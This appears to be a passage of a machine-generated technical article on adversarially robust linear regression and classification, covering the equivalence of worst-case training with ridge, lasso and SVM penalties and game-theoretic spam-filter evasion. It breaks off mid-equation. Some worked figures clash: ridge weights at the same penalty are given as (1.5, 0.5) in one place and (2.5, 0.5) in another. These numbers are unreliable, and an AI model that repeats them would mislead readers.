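# Adversarially robust linear models and the equivalence of robustness with regularization

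## What it means to train a linear model against the worst case

A linear model predicts an output by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the products. Ordinary training chooses weights that fit the data as given, while robust training chooses weights that minimize the largest error an adversary could cause by changing the data within set limits. The idea comes from robust optimization, a branch of operations research in which decisions are evaluated by their worst outcome over a range of possible data. Interest grew in the 2010s, when researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to an input could make neural networks fail.

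Statisticians already dealt with unreliable weights by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. For many limits on the adversary, worst-case training is equivalent to ordinary training plus such a penalty. Ridge regression was derived from a worst-case problem in the 1990s, and the lasso and the support vector machine were in 2008. These results raise the question of when protection against an adversary is equivalent to a penalty. Where it is, the penalty would correspond to a stated amount of noise in the data, and robustness might explain why penalized models predict well on new cases.

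### The model, its losses and the penalty

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_p)$ be an input and $b=(b_1,\dots,b_p)$ the weights. The prediction is the inner product $x\cdot b=x_1b_1+\dots+x_pb_p$. Given $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, the residual $r_i=y_i-x_i\cdot b$ is the error on example $i$, and least squares minimizes the total squared loss $\sum_i r_i^2$ over $b$.

In classification, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the sign of $x\cdot b$. The product $y(x\cdot b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the model's margin. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y(x\cdot b))$, which is $0$ when $y(x\cdot b)=1.5$, $0.6$ when it is $0.4$, and $3$ when it is $-2$. Most linear models also have a constant term, but the formulas below omit it because changing the input does not affect it.

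Suppose a data set has three examples, with inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ and outputs $3$, $1$ and $2$. Least squares gives the weights $(3,1)$, which fit the first two examples exactly. The third has an error of $2$ whatever the weights are, because its input is zero, so the total squared loss is $4$. This example has no effect on the least-squares weights, but its error depends on the weights once an adversary can move its input away from zero.

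Minimizing the training loss alone can produce a model that is very sensitive to small errors in its inputs. Suppose two features are almost equal on every training example, and least squares fits a chance pattern in the sample by giving them the weights $100$ and $-99$. The model predicts $1$ at the input $(1,1)$, but measuring the first feature $0.01$ too high raises the prediction to $2$. This is a case of overfitting, in which the loss is low on the training data and high on new data.

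The usual remedy is to minimize the loss plus a penalty $h(b)$. Ridge regression minimizes $\sum_i r_i^2+\lambda\sum_j b_j^2$, and the lasso minimizes $\sum_i r_i^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the small data set, ridge with $\lambda=1$ halves both weights, to $(1.5,\,0.5)$. The lasso subtracts the same amount from each weight and stops at zero, so with $\lambda=2$ it gives $(2,0)$ and drops the second feature. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, summarize the standard explanation, which is that the penalty helps by restricting the complexity of the classifier, and this limits how far the error on new data can be from the training error. Their own explanation uses the adversary instead of complexity.

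### The min-max problem

Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, pose robust regression as a min-max problem, here with a general loss $L$:

$$\min_b\ \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U}\ L\big(y-(X+\Delta)b\big).$$

The matrix $\Delta$ holds the changes to the inputs, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ contains every change the adversary may make. For each candidate weight vector $b$, the adversary, who knows $b$ and the outputs, picks the change that makes the loss largest. This largest loss is the worst-case loss at $b$, and the modeler chooses the $b$ that makes it smallest. The adversary changes only the inputs here, but this loses little generality. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) shows that a modified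 loss function can account for uncertainty about the outputs.

Nearly everything depends on the shape of $\mathcal U$. Under a per-example budget each input may move by a distance of at most $\delta$, the attack radius, and all inputs may move that far at once. Minimizing the sum of the resulting losses is adversarial training:

$$\min_b\ \sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|d_i\|\le\delta}\ \text{loss}\big(y_i,\ (x_i+d_i)\cdot b\big).$$

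A shared budget instead limits the total movement across examples, for example the sum of the distances. With weights $(3,1)$ and squared loss on the small data set, an adversary with such a budget uses all of it on the third example, the only one with a nonzero error. Xu and colleagues argue that per-example budgets make classifiers too cautious, because they let every example be at its worst case at the same time. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) puts both kinds of budget in one family for the squared loss. Example $i$ gets its own radius $t_i$, and the budget caps the $p$-norm of the list of radii, $(\sum_i t_i^p)^{1/p}$. At $p=2$, the examples share a budget on the sum of the squared radii. As $p$ goes to infinity, the cap applies only to the largest radius, which is adversarial training.

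The adversary can be a real person, such as a spammer who rewords messages to get past a filter. Often there is no real adversary, and the min-max problem allows for imprecise measurement or for new data generated by a slightly different process than the training data. In both cases, the attack radius is measured in the units of the inputs. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, count this as an advantage over the penalty strength $\lambda$, which has no such direct interpretation.

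Robust statistics is easily confused with robust optimization. It mostly studies how a given estimator reacts to slight contamination of the data, whereas robust optimization builds a new method from an existing one. Errors-in-variables regression also assumes that the inputs are wrong, but it looks for the correction that gives the best fit, which replaces the inner maximum with a minimum.

### Norms and dual norms

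Limiting the size of a change $d$ requires a measure of size, such as a norm $\|\cdot\|$. A norm is zero only for the zero vector, it satisfies $\|cd\|=|c|\,\|d\|$ for any number $c$, and the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. The three norms that matter most are the Euclidean norm $\|d\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}$, the maximum norm $\|d\|_\infty=\max_j|d_j|$ and the sum of absolute values $\|d\|_1=\sum_j|d_j|$.

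A change $d$ of the input moves the prediction by $d\cdot b$. The dual norm is the most that a change of norm at most $1$ can achieve:

$$\|b\|_*=\max_{\|d\|\le1}\ d\cdot b.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $d\cdot b\le\|d\|_2\|b\|_2$, with equality when $d$ points along $b$. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, because if no entry of $d$ exceeds $1$ in size, then $d\cdot b\le\sum_j|b_j|$, and $d_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)$ reaches the bound. Conversely, the dual of the sum of absolute values is the maximum norm, so an adversary limited in the sum of absolute changes does best to put the whole change on the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. For the weights $(3,1)$, a perturbation of size $1$ can move the prediction by up to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ if its size is measured in the Euclidean norm, $4$ in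 the maximum norm and $3$ in the sum of absolute values.

### The one-point formula

With the dual norm in hand, the adversary's problem on a single example has an exact solution. For every input $x$, output $y$ and weight vector $b$,

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\ |y-(x+d)\cdot b|\;=\;|y-x\cdot b|+\delta\|b\|_*.$$

The proof has two halves. Let $r=y-x\cdot b$ be the residual before the attack. The residual afterwards is $r-d\cdot b$, and for any allowed $d$ the triangle inequality and the definition of the dual norm give

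$$|r-d\cdot b|\ \le\ |r|+|d\cdot b|\ \le\ |r|+\delta\|b\|_*.$$

So the adversary can do no better than the right-hand side. To see that the bound is within reach, take a vector $u$ of norm at most $1$ with $u\cdot b=\|b\|_*$ (one exists, because the maximum in the definition is attained) and set

$$d^\star=-\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\delta\,u,$$

with either sign if $r=0$. Then $r-d^\star\cdot b=r+\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\delta\|b\|_*$, whose absolute value is exactly $|r|+\delta\|b\|_*$.

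In the Euclidean case $u=b/\|b\|_2$, so the worst change moves the input by the full radius along the weight vector, in whichever direction increases the existing error. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) start their analysis from this fact in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. In the maximum norm, the worst change moves every feature by the full $\delta$, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

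With weights $(3,1)$, the third example of the small data set has a residual of $2$, so the adversary increases the error by lowering the prediction. For $\delta=0.1$, the Euclidean attack moves the input from $(0,0)$ to about $(-0.095,\,-0.032)$, which raises the error from $2$ to $2.316$. The maximum-norm attack moves the input to $(-0.1,-0.1)$, which raises the error to $2.4$.

By the same arithmetic, a linear model can be fragile. A model with 1,000 features and a weight of $0.1$ on each has $\|b\|_1=100$, so changing every feature by $0.01$ can move its prediction by 1. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that formulas of this kind served as a counterexample to the view that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear.

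Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to general convex losses, using convex duality. A shorter argument gives the intuition. As $d$ runs over all allowed changes, $d\cdot b$ runs over the interval from $-\delta\|b\|_*$ to $\delta\|b\|_*$, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. For the squared loss, the worst case is $(|r|+\delta\|b\|_*)^2$. For the hinge loss, it is $\max(0,\ 1-y(x\cdot b)+\delta\|b\|_*)$, since the adversary always pushes against the correct label. Both formulas eliminate the inner maximum, leaving a convex problem in $b$ alone.

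### Exact equivalence and path equivalence

The term $\delta\|b\|_*$ already looks like a penalty. Whether it is one depends on the loss around it. With the absolute error as the loss, adding up the one-point formula over all examples gives

$$\sum_i|r_i|+n\delta\|b\|_*,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a fixed multiple of a norm, at every $b$. This is exact equivalence: for every weight vector, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the data. Bertsimas and Copenhaver use this strict sense, and demand equality for every residual vector and every $b$.

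With the squared loss the sum is

$$\sum_i r_i^2+2\delta\|b\|_*\sum_i|r_i|+n\delta^2\|b\|_*^2.$$

The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the size of the errors, so it penalizes large weights more heavily when the model fits badly. No fixed penalty does this, so the equivalence with regularization is not exact.

Two methods are path equivalent if they give the same solutions once their parameters are suitably matched. The standard example is the lasso and the square-root lasso, which minimizes $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}+\mu\sum_j|b_j|$. The gradient of a squared length is twice the length times the gradient of the length, so a lasso solution at strength $\lambda$ with residual vector $\hat r$ also solves the square-root lasso at $\mu=\lambda/(2\|\hat r\|_2)$. *High-dimensional regression with potential prior information on variable importance* (2021) states this rule in a different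 scaling, with the condition that the residual is not zero. In the small data set, the third example guarantees a nonzero residual. For that data set, $\lambda=1$ gives the weights $(2.5,\,0.5)$ and a residual of length $2.121$, so $\mu\approx0.236$. Doubling $\lambda$ to $2$ gives $(2,0)$ and $\mu\approx0.408$, which is less than double.

Because of that last number, the match between $\mu$ and $\lambda$ depends on the data, so if $\mu$ measures an amount of noise, $\lambda$ does not measure it in any fixed unit. Researchers often pass over this dependence. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note in a footnote that their basic uncertainty sets yield problems equivalent, but not identical, to ridge regression and the lasso, and that they follow convention in ignoring the difference. Xu and colleagues likewise minimize the length of the residual, not its square, and note that the two versions agree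 after a change of coefficient.

Path equivalence can also fail, as the small data set shows. Ridge regression multiplies both weights by the same factor here, so all its solutions have the ratio $3:1$. Adversarial training with squared loss and Euclidean changes returns the least-squares weights $(3,1)$ unchanged up to a radius of about $0.14$. At $0.2$ it gives roughly $(2.86,\,1)$, which ridge regression does not produce for any value of $\lambda$. At radii above about $0.53$ both weights are exactly zero, which ridge regression reaches only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

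Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the solutions do match if the outputs are never negative, each feature averages to zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough. In the small data set each feature averages $1/3$, so their result does not apply.

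## 1995 to 1997: noise in the data and ridge regression

Adversarial training with squared loss need not give a ridge solution, as the small data set showed. Two other treatments of noisy inputs from the 1990s do lead to ridge regression. One minimizes the squared loss averaged over random noise, and the other minimizes the loss under the worst noise, with a limit on the total noise across all examples.

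### Averaging over random noise

In the early 1990s, researchers who trained neural networks sometimes added a new random vector to each input every time they used it in training. The noise made the data points harder to fit individually, and researchers had found in experiments that this could improve predictions on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the practice amounts to adding a penalty from the Tikhonov family, which penalizes the squared size of a function and its derivatives. The derivatives of a linear function are its weights, so ridge regression belongs to this family.

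For a linear model the derivation takes one line. Let $\xi$ be a random vector whose entries have mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ and are uncorrelated with each other. Adding $\xi$ to the input turns the residual $r$ into $r-\xi\cdot b$, and the expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb E\,(r-\xi\cdot b)^2=r^2-2r\,\mathbb E[\xi\cdot b]+\mathbb E[(\xi\cdot b)^2]=r^2+\eta^2\|b\|_2^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the cross products average to zero, which leaves $\eta^2b_j^2$ for each feature. Summing over the $n$ examples gives $\sum_i r_i^2+n\eta^2\|b\|_2^2$, the ridge regression objective with $\lambda=n\eta^2$. On the small data set, ridge with $\lambda=1$ corresponds to noise of variance $1/3$, or a standard deviation of about $0.58$, in every entry of the input matrix.

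A nonlinear model $f$ requires an approximation, so Bishop assumes that the noise is small and expands $f(x+\xi)$ to second order. The added term then has two parts, one with the squared first derivatives of $f$ and one with the error $f(x)-y$ multiplied by the second derivatives. The second part has no lower bound, so it is unsuitable as a training objective. Bishop removes it by considering only the minimum of the loss. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the best function under noise differs from the average output at each input by an amount of order $\eta^2$. The errors at each input then nearly average out, and the second part shrinks to order $\eta^4$. A linear model's second derivatives are zero, so the ridge result needs neither small noise nor a large sample.

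The equivalence between input noise and ridge regression requires the squared loss. Bishop repeats the calculation for the cross-entropy loss, which logistic regression uses, and finds that each squared derivative picks up a factor of $1/(f(1-f))$, where $f$ is the predicted probability. In a linear logistic model the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $j$ is $f(1-f)b_j$, so an example contributes a penalty of $\tfrac12\eta^2f(1-f)\|b\|_2^2$. This penalty is largest for examples near the decision boundary and almost zero for examples with a predicted probability close to 0 or 1. Under the squared loss, the penalty is the same for every example because that loss has the same curvature everywhere.

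Bishop also describes a shortcut for small noise, which is to train on the clean data and then correct the weights once using the curvature of the loss. On the small data set with $\lambda=0.1$, the correction gives $(2.7,\,0.9)$, while ridge regression gives about $(2.73,\,0.91)$.

### The worst noise of bounded size

Bishop's noise has a mean and a variance. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, assume only that the errors in the data are bounded, and they minimize the worst-case residual. The usual bound is on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. With a matrix $\Delta$ of changes to the inputs and a vector $\delta$ of changes to the outputs, the problem is

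$$\min_b\ \max_{\|[\Delta\ \ \delta]\|_F\le\rho}\ \big\|(y+\delta)-(X+\Delta)b\big\|_2 .$$

Also in 1997, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues posed a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*. They argued that an explicit bound on the noise keeps a method from assuming more noise than the data could contain, as errors-in-variables regression can.

Suppose first that only the inputs are noisy, with $\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda$. Then for every $b$,

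$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda}\|y-(X+\Delta)b\|_2=\|y-Xb\|_2+\lambda\|b\|_2 .$$

The proof has the same shape as the one for a single point. Write $r=y-Xb$. The triangle inequality gives $\|r-\Delta b\|_2\le\|r\|_2+\|\Delta b\|_2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row of $\Delta$, gives $\|\Delta b\|_2\le\|\Delta\|_F\|b\|_2\le\lambda\|b\|_2$. To reach the bound when $r$ and $b$ are not zero, the adversary chooses

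$$\Delta^\star=-\lambda\,\frac{r\,b^\top}{\|r\|_2\,\|b\|_2},$$

where $r\,b^\top$ is the matrix with entries $r_ib_j$. Its Frobenius norm is $\|r\|_2\|b\|_2$, so $\Delta^\star$ uses exactly the budget $\lambda$. The new residual is $r-\Delta^\star b=r\,(1+\lambda\|b\|_2/\|r\|_2)$, whose length is $\|r\|_2+\lambda\|b\|_2$. If $r=0$, any unit vector can take the place of $r/\|r\|_2$, and if $b=0$ there is nothing to prove.

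The matrix $\Delta^\star$ moves every input along the weight vector, as the attack on a single point does, but it moves each one by a distance proportional to that example's residual.

Lobo et al. (1998) derive the same penalty by bounding the largest singular value of $\Delta$ instead of its Frobenius norm. Their uncertainty set is larger, but this doesn't increase the worst-case loss, because $\Delta^\star$ has rank one and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices. Later work bounded the noise in each column separately, which leads to the lasso, and then determined for which matrix norms robustness is equivalent to a penalty.

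Noise in the outputs fits into the same proof if the output is treated as one more feature with a weight of $-1$. The weight vector becomes $(b,-1)$, and the worst-case residual under the joint bound is

$$\|y-Xb\|_2+\rho\sqrt{\|b\|_2^2+1}.$$

Lobo et al. show that if the two kinds of noise are instead bounded separately, with $\|\delta\|_2\le\xi$, then $\delta$ adds only the constant $\xi$ and does not change the best weights.

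Minimizing either expression is a second-order cone program, which minimizes a linear function under constraints that cap the length of one linear expression by another. For the joint bound the program is

$$\min_{b,t,s}\ t+\rho s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|y-Xb\|_2\le t,\quad \|(b,1)\|_2\le s .$$

Standard solvers handle the problem and can also accept additional constraints, such as nonnegative weights. Without additional constraints, El Ghaoui and Lebret's algorithm is faster. It takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix, the factorization that also makes it quick to compute ridge solutions at many penalty strengths.

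### The ridge coefficient depends on the data

Ridge regression appears when the gradient of the worst-case residual is set to zero. For noise in the inputs only, and with $r$ and $b$ not zero, this gives

$$-\frac{X^\top r}{\|r\|_2}+\lambda\frac{b}{\|b\|_2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X^\top(y-Xb)=\mu b\quad\text{with}\quad \mu=\lambda\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|b\|_2}.$$

The equation $X^\top(y-Xb)=\mu b$ is the optimality condition for ridge regression with coefficient $\mu$, so the robust weights are ridge weights. However, $\mu$ depends on the residual and the weights at the solution, so the noise bound alone does not determine it.

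On the small data set, every ridge solution is $(3,1)$ multiplied by some $s$ between $0$ and $1$. The optimality condition reduces to $10(1-s)^2=\lambda^2\,(10(1-s)^2+4)$. For $\lambda=0.5$ this gives $s\approx0.635$, weights of about $(1.90,\,0.63)$ and an effective ridge coefficient of about $0.575$. The largest residual norm that input changes of total size $0.5$ can cause is about $3.31$ at these weights and $3.58$ at the least-squares weights. El Ghaoui and Lebret count exact worst-case guarantees of this kind as an advantage over ordinary ridge regression.

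They also present the method as a rigorous way to compute the penalty strength. The calculation is rigorous, but someone has to supply the noise bound. The result also depends strongly on the data, even on the third example, which affects neither the least-squares weights nor ridge regression with a fixed coefficient. If that example's output rises from $2$ to $4$ while $\lambda$ stays at $0.5$, the effective coefficient rises from $0.575$ to about $2.71$ and the robust weights shrink to about $(0.81,\,0.27)$, because the same perturbation adds more to the squared error when the residual is larger.

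Conversely, any ridge solution with nonzero residual and weights is also the robust solution for noise of size $\lambda=\mu\|b\|_2/\|r\|_2$. On the small data set, the ridge weights for $\mu=1$ are optimal against a worst-case change of total size $0.62$. The ridge and robust paths contain the same nonzero solutions here, but the robust path reaches zero weights at a finite noise level, $\lambda\approx0.845$.

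These results use the length of the residual vector, not its square. Squaring the worst-case residual leaves the minimizer unchanged, because squaring preserves the order of nonnegative numbers. But it creates the cross term $2\lambda\|r\|_2\|b\|_2$, which rules out exact equivalence, as the cross term in adversarial training does. The penalty $\lambda\|b\|_2$ is therefore exact only for the unsquared loss, and the link to ridge regression is path equivalence. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that the squared loss can be kept with more complicated uncertainty sets.

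### Noise with structure

A Frobenius bound lets the adversary change every entry of the data independently, which can be unrealistic. For example, if the features are the last few readings of a sensor, each reading appears in several rows, once for each delay, and the input matrix is Toeplitz (constant along its diagonals). An error in one reading then changes all its copies together.

To describe such noise, let $\Delta=u_1A_1+\dots+u_qA_q$, where the matrices $A_j$ are fixed and the adversary controls only the numbers $u_j$, with $\|u\|_2\le\rho$. The residual becomes $r-Mu$, where the columns of $M$ are the vectors $A_jb$. For fixed $b$, the adversary maximizes a convex quadratic function over a ball. This is not a convex problem, but a convex dual gives its exact value. The modeler looks for numbers $t$ and $\tau$ such that

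$$\|r-Mu\|_2^2\le t+\tau\|u\|_2^2\quad\text{for every }u,$$

and minimizes $t+\rho^2\tau$ over $t$, $\tau$ and $b$. The inequality is equivalent to a condition that a certain matrix, linear in all the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, and El Ghaoui and Lebret show that the structured problem is solvable in polynomial time.

When the noise is structured, its worst-case effect usually no longer reduces to the simple penalty. Suppose a miscalibrated instrument adds the same unknown amount, at most $0.1$ in size, to the first feature of all three examples in the small data set. At the least-squares weights, the worst-case residual norm is $\sqrt{4+1.2+0.27}\approx2.34$. An adversary with the same Frobenius budget, $0.1\sqrt3\approx0.173$, but not restricted to this structure could reach $2.55$. The term $1.2$ comes from the sum of the residuals multiplied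 by the first weight, so the effect of the noise again depends on how the model fits the data.

Noise can also be bounded separately for each row. Lobo et al. (1998) let each input vary within its own ellipsoid, given by a matrix $P_i$, and obtain the worst-case residual $\big(\sum_i(|r_i|+\|P_ib\|_2)^2\big)^{1/2}$. If every $P_i$ is $\delta$ times the identity, minimizing this residual is the same as adversarial training with squared loss and Euclidean attacks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat noise confined to certain columns, where the penalty applies only to the weights of the uncertain features.

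### Average noise and worst-case noise

The random and adversarial derivations can be compared directly by giving both the same uncertainty set. Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, regard worst-case solutions as too cautious and instead average the squared loss uniformly over the set. For the norm-bounded sets they consider, the entries of $\Delta$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, so Bishop's calculation gives ridge regression. They contribute a formula for the coefficient. If each entry is at most $\rho$ in absolute value, its variance is $\rho^2/3$ and the coefficient is $n\rho^2/3$. If the absolute values of all entries sum to at most $\rho$, the coefficient is $2n\rho^2/((np+1)(np+2))$, where $p$ is the number of features.

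For a Frobenius ball of radius $\rho$, direct calculation gives a coefficient of $n\rho^2/(np+2)$. Bertsimas and Ma state it as $1/p$ for every radius, which is close to the correct value only when $\rho=1$ and the sample is large. On the small data set with $\rho=0.5$, the correct coefficient is about $0.094$, and the weights are about $(2.74,\,0.91)$. The worst case over the same ball gave a coefficient of $0.575$, about six times as large.

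The gap has two causes. A random change spreads over all entries of the matrix, and most of it points in directions that barely affect the predictions, while the worst change lies entirely along the weight vector. Random changes also raise the errors as often as they lower them, so their first-order effects cancel and the average penalty grows with $\rho^2$, whereas the worst-case penalty grows in proportion to $\rho$ when the noise is small. At $\rho=0.05$ the two coefficients are about $0.0009$ and $0.033$, a ratio of $35$.

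The averaged problem is not ridge regression when the uncertainty set is lopsided, for instance when a sensor can read too high but never too low. The mean of $\Delta$ is then not zero, so a term that multiplies the residuals by the weights remains after averaging. Symmetry about zero removes that term, but the result may still not be ordinary ridge regression. If one feature is noisier than the others, averaging penalizes its weight more heavily.

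Bertsimas and Ma also compared the two methods on ten public regression data sets. They perturbed the data with random draws from four kinds of uncertainty set at six radii, then trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the rest. Averaging lowered the mean squared test error by 0.4% to 0.9% on average. On synthetic data the advantage shrank as the number of examples or informative features grew. The averaged method is designed for random perturbations, and the experiments did not include an adversary. The worst-case method in these tests minimized $\|r\|_2+\lambda\|b\|_2$, whose nonzero solutions are also ridge solutions unless the model fits the data exactly. The measured difference therefore comes almost entirely from how strongly each method shrank the weights.

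## 2004 to 2011: games against spammers and classifiers robust to deleted features

In the regression problems of the 1990s, the noise bound represented measurement error, whereas email filters face a real opponent. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Spammers add, drop or swap whole words rather than making changes that are small in some norm, and each change makes the message a little worse at selling the product.

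### A spammer who pays for every change

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled spam filtering as a game between the filter's designer and a spammer. In their experiments, the designer gains 1 for every email the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for every spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate email the filter blocks. The spammer gains 20 for every spam message delivered and loses some amount for each change to it.

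The filter is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. For each feature, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the observed value's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate email. It adds these logarithms and flags the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. When each feature records whether a particular word is present, this is a linear classifier.

Let $g$ be the amount by which a spam message exceeds the threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score by at least $g$. Write $\delta_{iv}=1$ if the spammer changes feature $i$ to the value $v$, and $\delta_{iv}=0$ otherwise. If that change costs $W_{iv}$ and lowers the score by $G_{iv}$, the problem is

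$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{i,v}W_{iv}\delta_{iv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}G_{iv}\delta_{iv}\ge g,\qquad \sum_v\delta_{iv}\le1,\qquad \delta_{iv}\in\{0,1\}.$$

This is an integer program of the knapsack type, and greedily choosing the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost does not always solve it. Suppose the score must fall by at least $g=5$, and three changes are available, which lower it by $4$, $3$ and $2$ at costs of $3$, $2$ and $2$. A greedy spammer makes the second change and then the first, at a total cost of $5$. The second and third changes together lower the score by $5$ at a total cost of $4$.

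Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole numbers and use dynamic programming. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest price at which changes to the first $i$ features can lower the score by $w$. Then

$$F(i,w)=\min_v\ \big[W_{iv}+F(i-1,\,w-G_{iv})\big],$$

where one of the options $v$ is to leave the feature alone at no cost. The running time grows in proportion to the rounded gap times the total number of feature values. If the cheapest disguise costs less than $20$, the spammer uses it, and otherwise the message goes out unchanged.

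The designer replies by working out what the spammer would send. If $A(x)$ is the spammer's version of message $x$, a spam message arrives in the form $x'$ with probability

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

This makes the filter more likely to flag an email just under the old threshold, because it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that a spammer would disguise as that email. An email that the old filter would have flagged now passes if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a sensible spammer would have done so before sending it. The full sum has too many terms to compute, but a lower bound that counts only originals differing from $x'$ in one feature worked well.

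The experiments used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add words, with a penalty of 1 per word or 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms, with a penalty of 1 per word. With the classifier's penalty for blocking a legitimate email set to 10, the errors were as follows.

| Attack | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate blocked | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed | Adversary-aware filter: legitimate blocked |
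|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words gets every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the designer's response recovers all of that loss. It also removes the two false alarms, because the legitimate emails that looked like unaltered spam no longer look like spam. These conditions favor the designer, who knows the spammer's costs exactly and faces a spammer who expects the ordinary filter.

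A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that one always exists if every change to a message either has a cost of one unit or is impossible. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. That number doubles with each word in the vocabulary, and both players would need the exact probability of every message, so the result has little practical use. The main analysis gives each player a single move. When Dalvi and colleagues continued the game with added words, it never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The spammer adds the words most typical of legitimate mail, and the next filter stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then stops using them, and they become signs of legitimate mail again.

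The spammer in this game knows the filter's weights, but *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumes that the attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Each unit of change in feature $j$ adds $a_j$ to a total that the attacker tries to minimize. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest ratio $|b_j|/a_j$. A limit on the sum of absolute changes also leads to changing a single feature. The attacker can estimate the ratios by moving one feature at a time until the classification flips. Lowd and Meek prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough to get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the smallest total. For features that are only present or absent, with equal $a_j$, they prove a factor of 2.

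They tried the second method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. An attacker choosing among 1,000 common English words needed a median of 34 word changes and about 25,000 queries to pass a naive Bayes filter. For a maximum entropy filter (a form of logistic regression), the medians were 12 changes and about 10,000 queries. These medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a word that mattered (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes and queries to evade because it had more large weights.

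### Deleting the features that matter most

Dalvi and colleagues need costs and probabilities for everything the spammer might do. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, need neither. Their adversary may set up to $K$ features to zero in each example, choosing them separately each time. The budget limits the number of features changed instead of the distance moved. This adversary can model words removed from spam, dead pixels in a camera, and failed sensors.

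For an example $(x,y)$ with label $y=\pm1$, let $c_j=y\,b_jx_j$ be the contribution of feature $j$ to the margin. Deleting a feature removes its contribution, so the worst deletion takes out the $K$ largest. The worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y(x\cdot b)+s\big),\qquad s=\text{the sum of the }K\text{ largest }c_j.$$

If the contributions are $4$, $3$, $1$ and $-1$, the margin is $7$ and the hinge loss is zero. With $K=2$, the adversary removes the $4$ and the $3$, so the margin falls to $0$ and the loss rises to $1$. Globerson and Roweis add these worst-case losses over the examples, multiply by a constant $C$, and add the support vector machine's usual term $\tfrac12\|b\|_2^2$.

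Computing $s$ for given weights only takes sorting. Minimizing over the weights is harder, because $s$ is itself a maximum over all sets of $K$ features. The first step is to write it as a linear program:

$$s=\max_a\ \sum_j a_jc_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_j\le1,\quad \sum_j a_j=K.$$

Fractional values of $a_j$ do not raise the maximum, since a linear function is largest at a corner of this set and every corner consists of zeros and ones. (The program deletes exactly $K$ features. That equals deleting up to $K$ whenever at least $K$ contributions are not negative, as in text, where most words are absent.)

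Now take any number $z$ and any $v_j\ge0$ with $z+v_j\ge c_j$ for every $j$. Then

$$\sum_j a_jc_j\ \le\ \sum_j a_j(z+v_j)\ \le\ Kz+\sum_j v_j,$$

so each such choice gives an upper bound on $s$. Linear-programming duality guarantees that the smallest of these bounds equals $s$. To see it directly, let $z$ be the $K$-th largest contribution and $v_j$ the excess of $c_j$ over $z$, or zero if there is none. For the contributions above, $z=3$ and $v_1=1$ give $2\cdot3+1=7$, which is the sum of the two largest.

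The inner maximum has thus become a minimum, which merges with the minimization over the weights:

$$\min_{b,\xi,z,v}\ \tfrac12\|b\|_2^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
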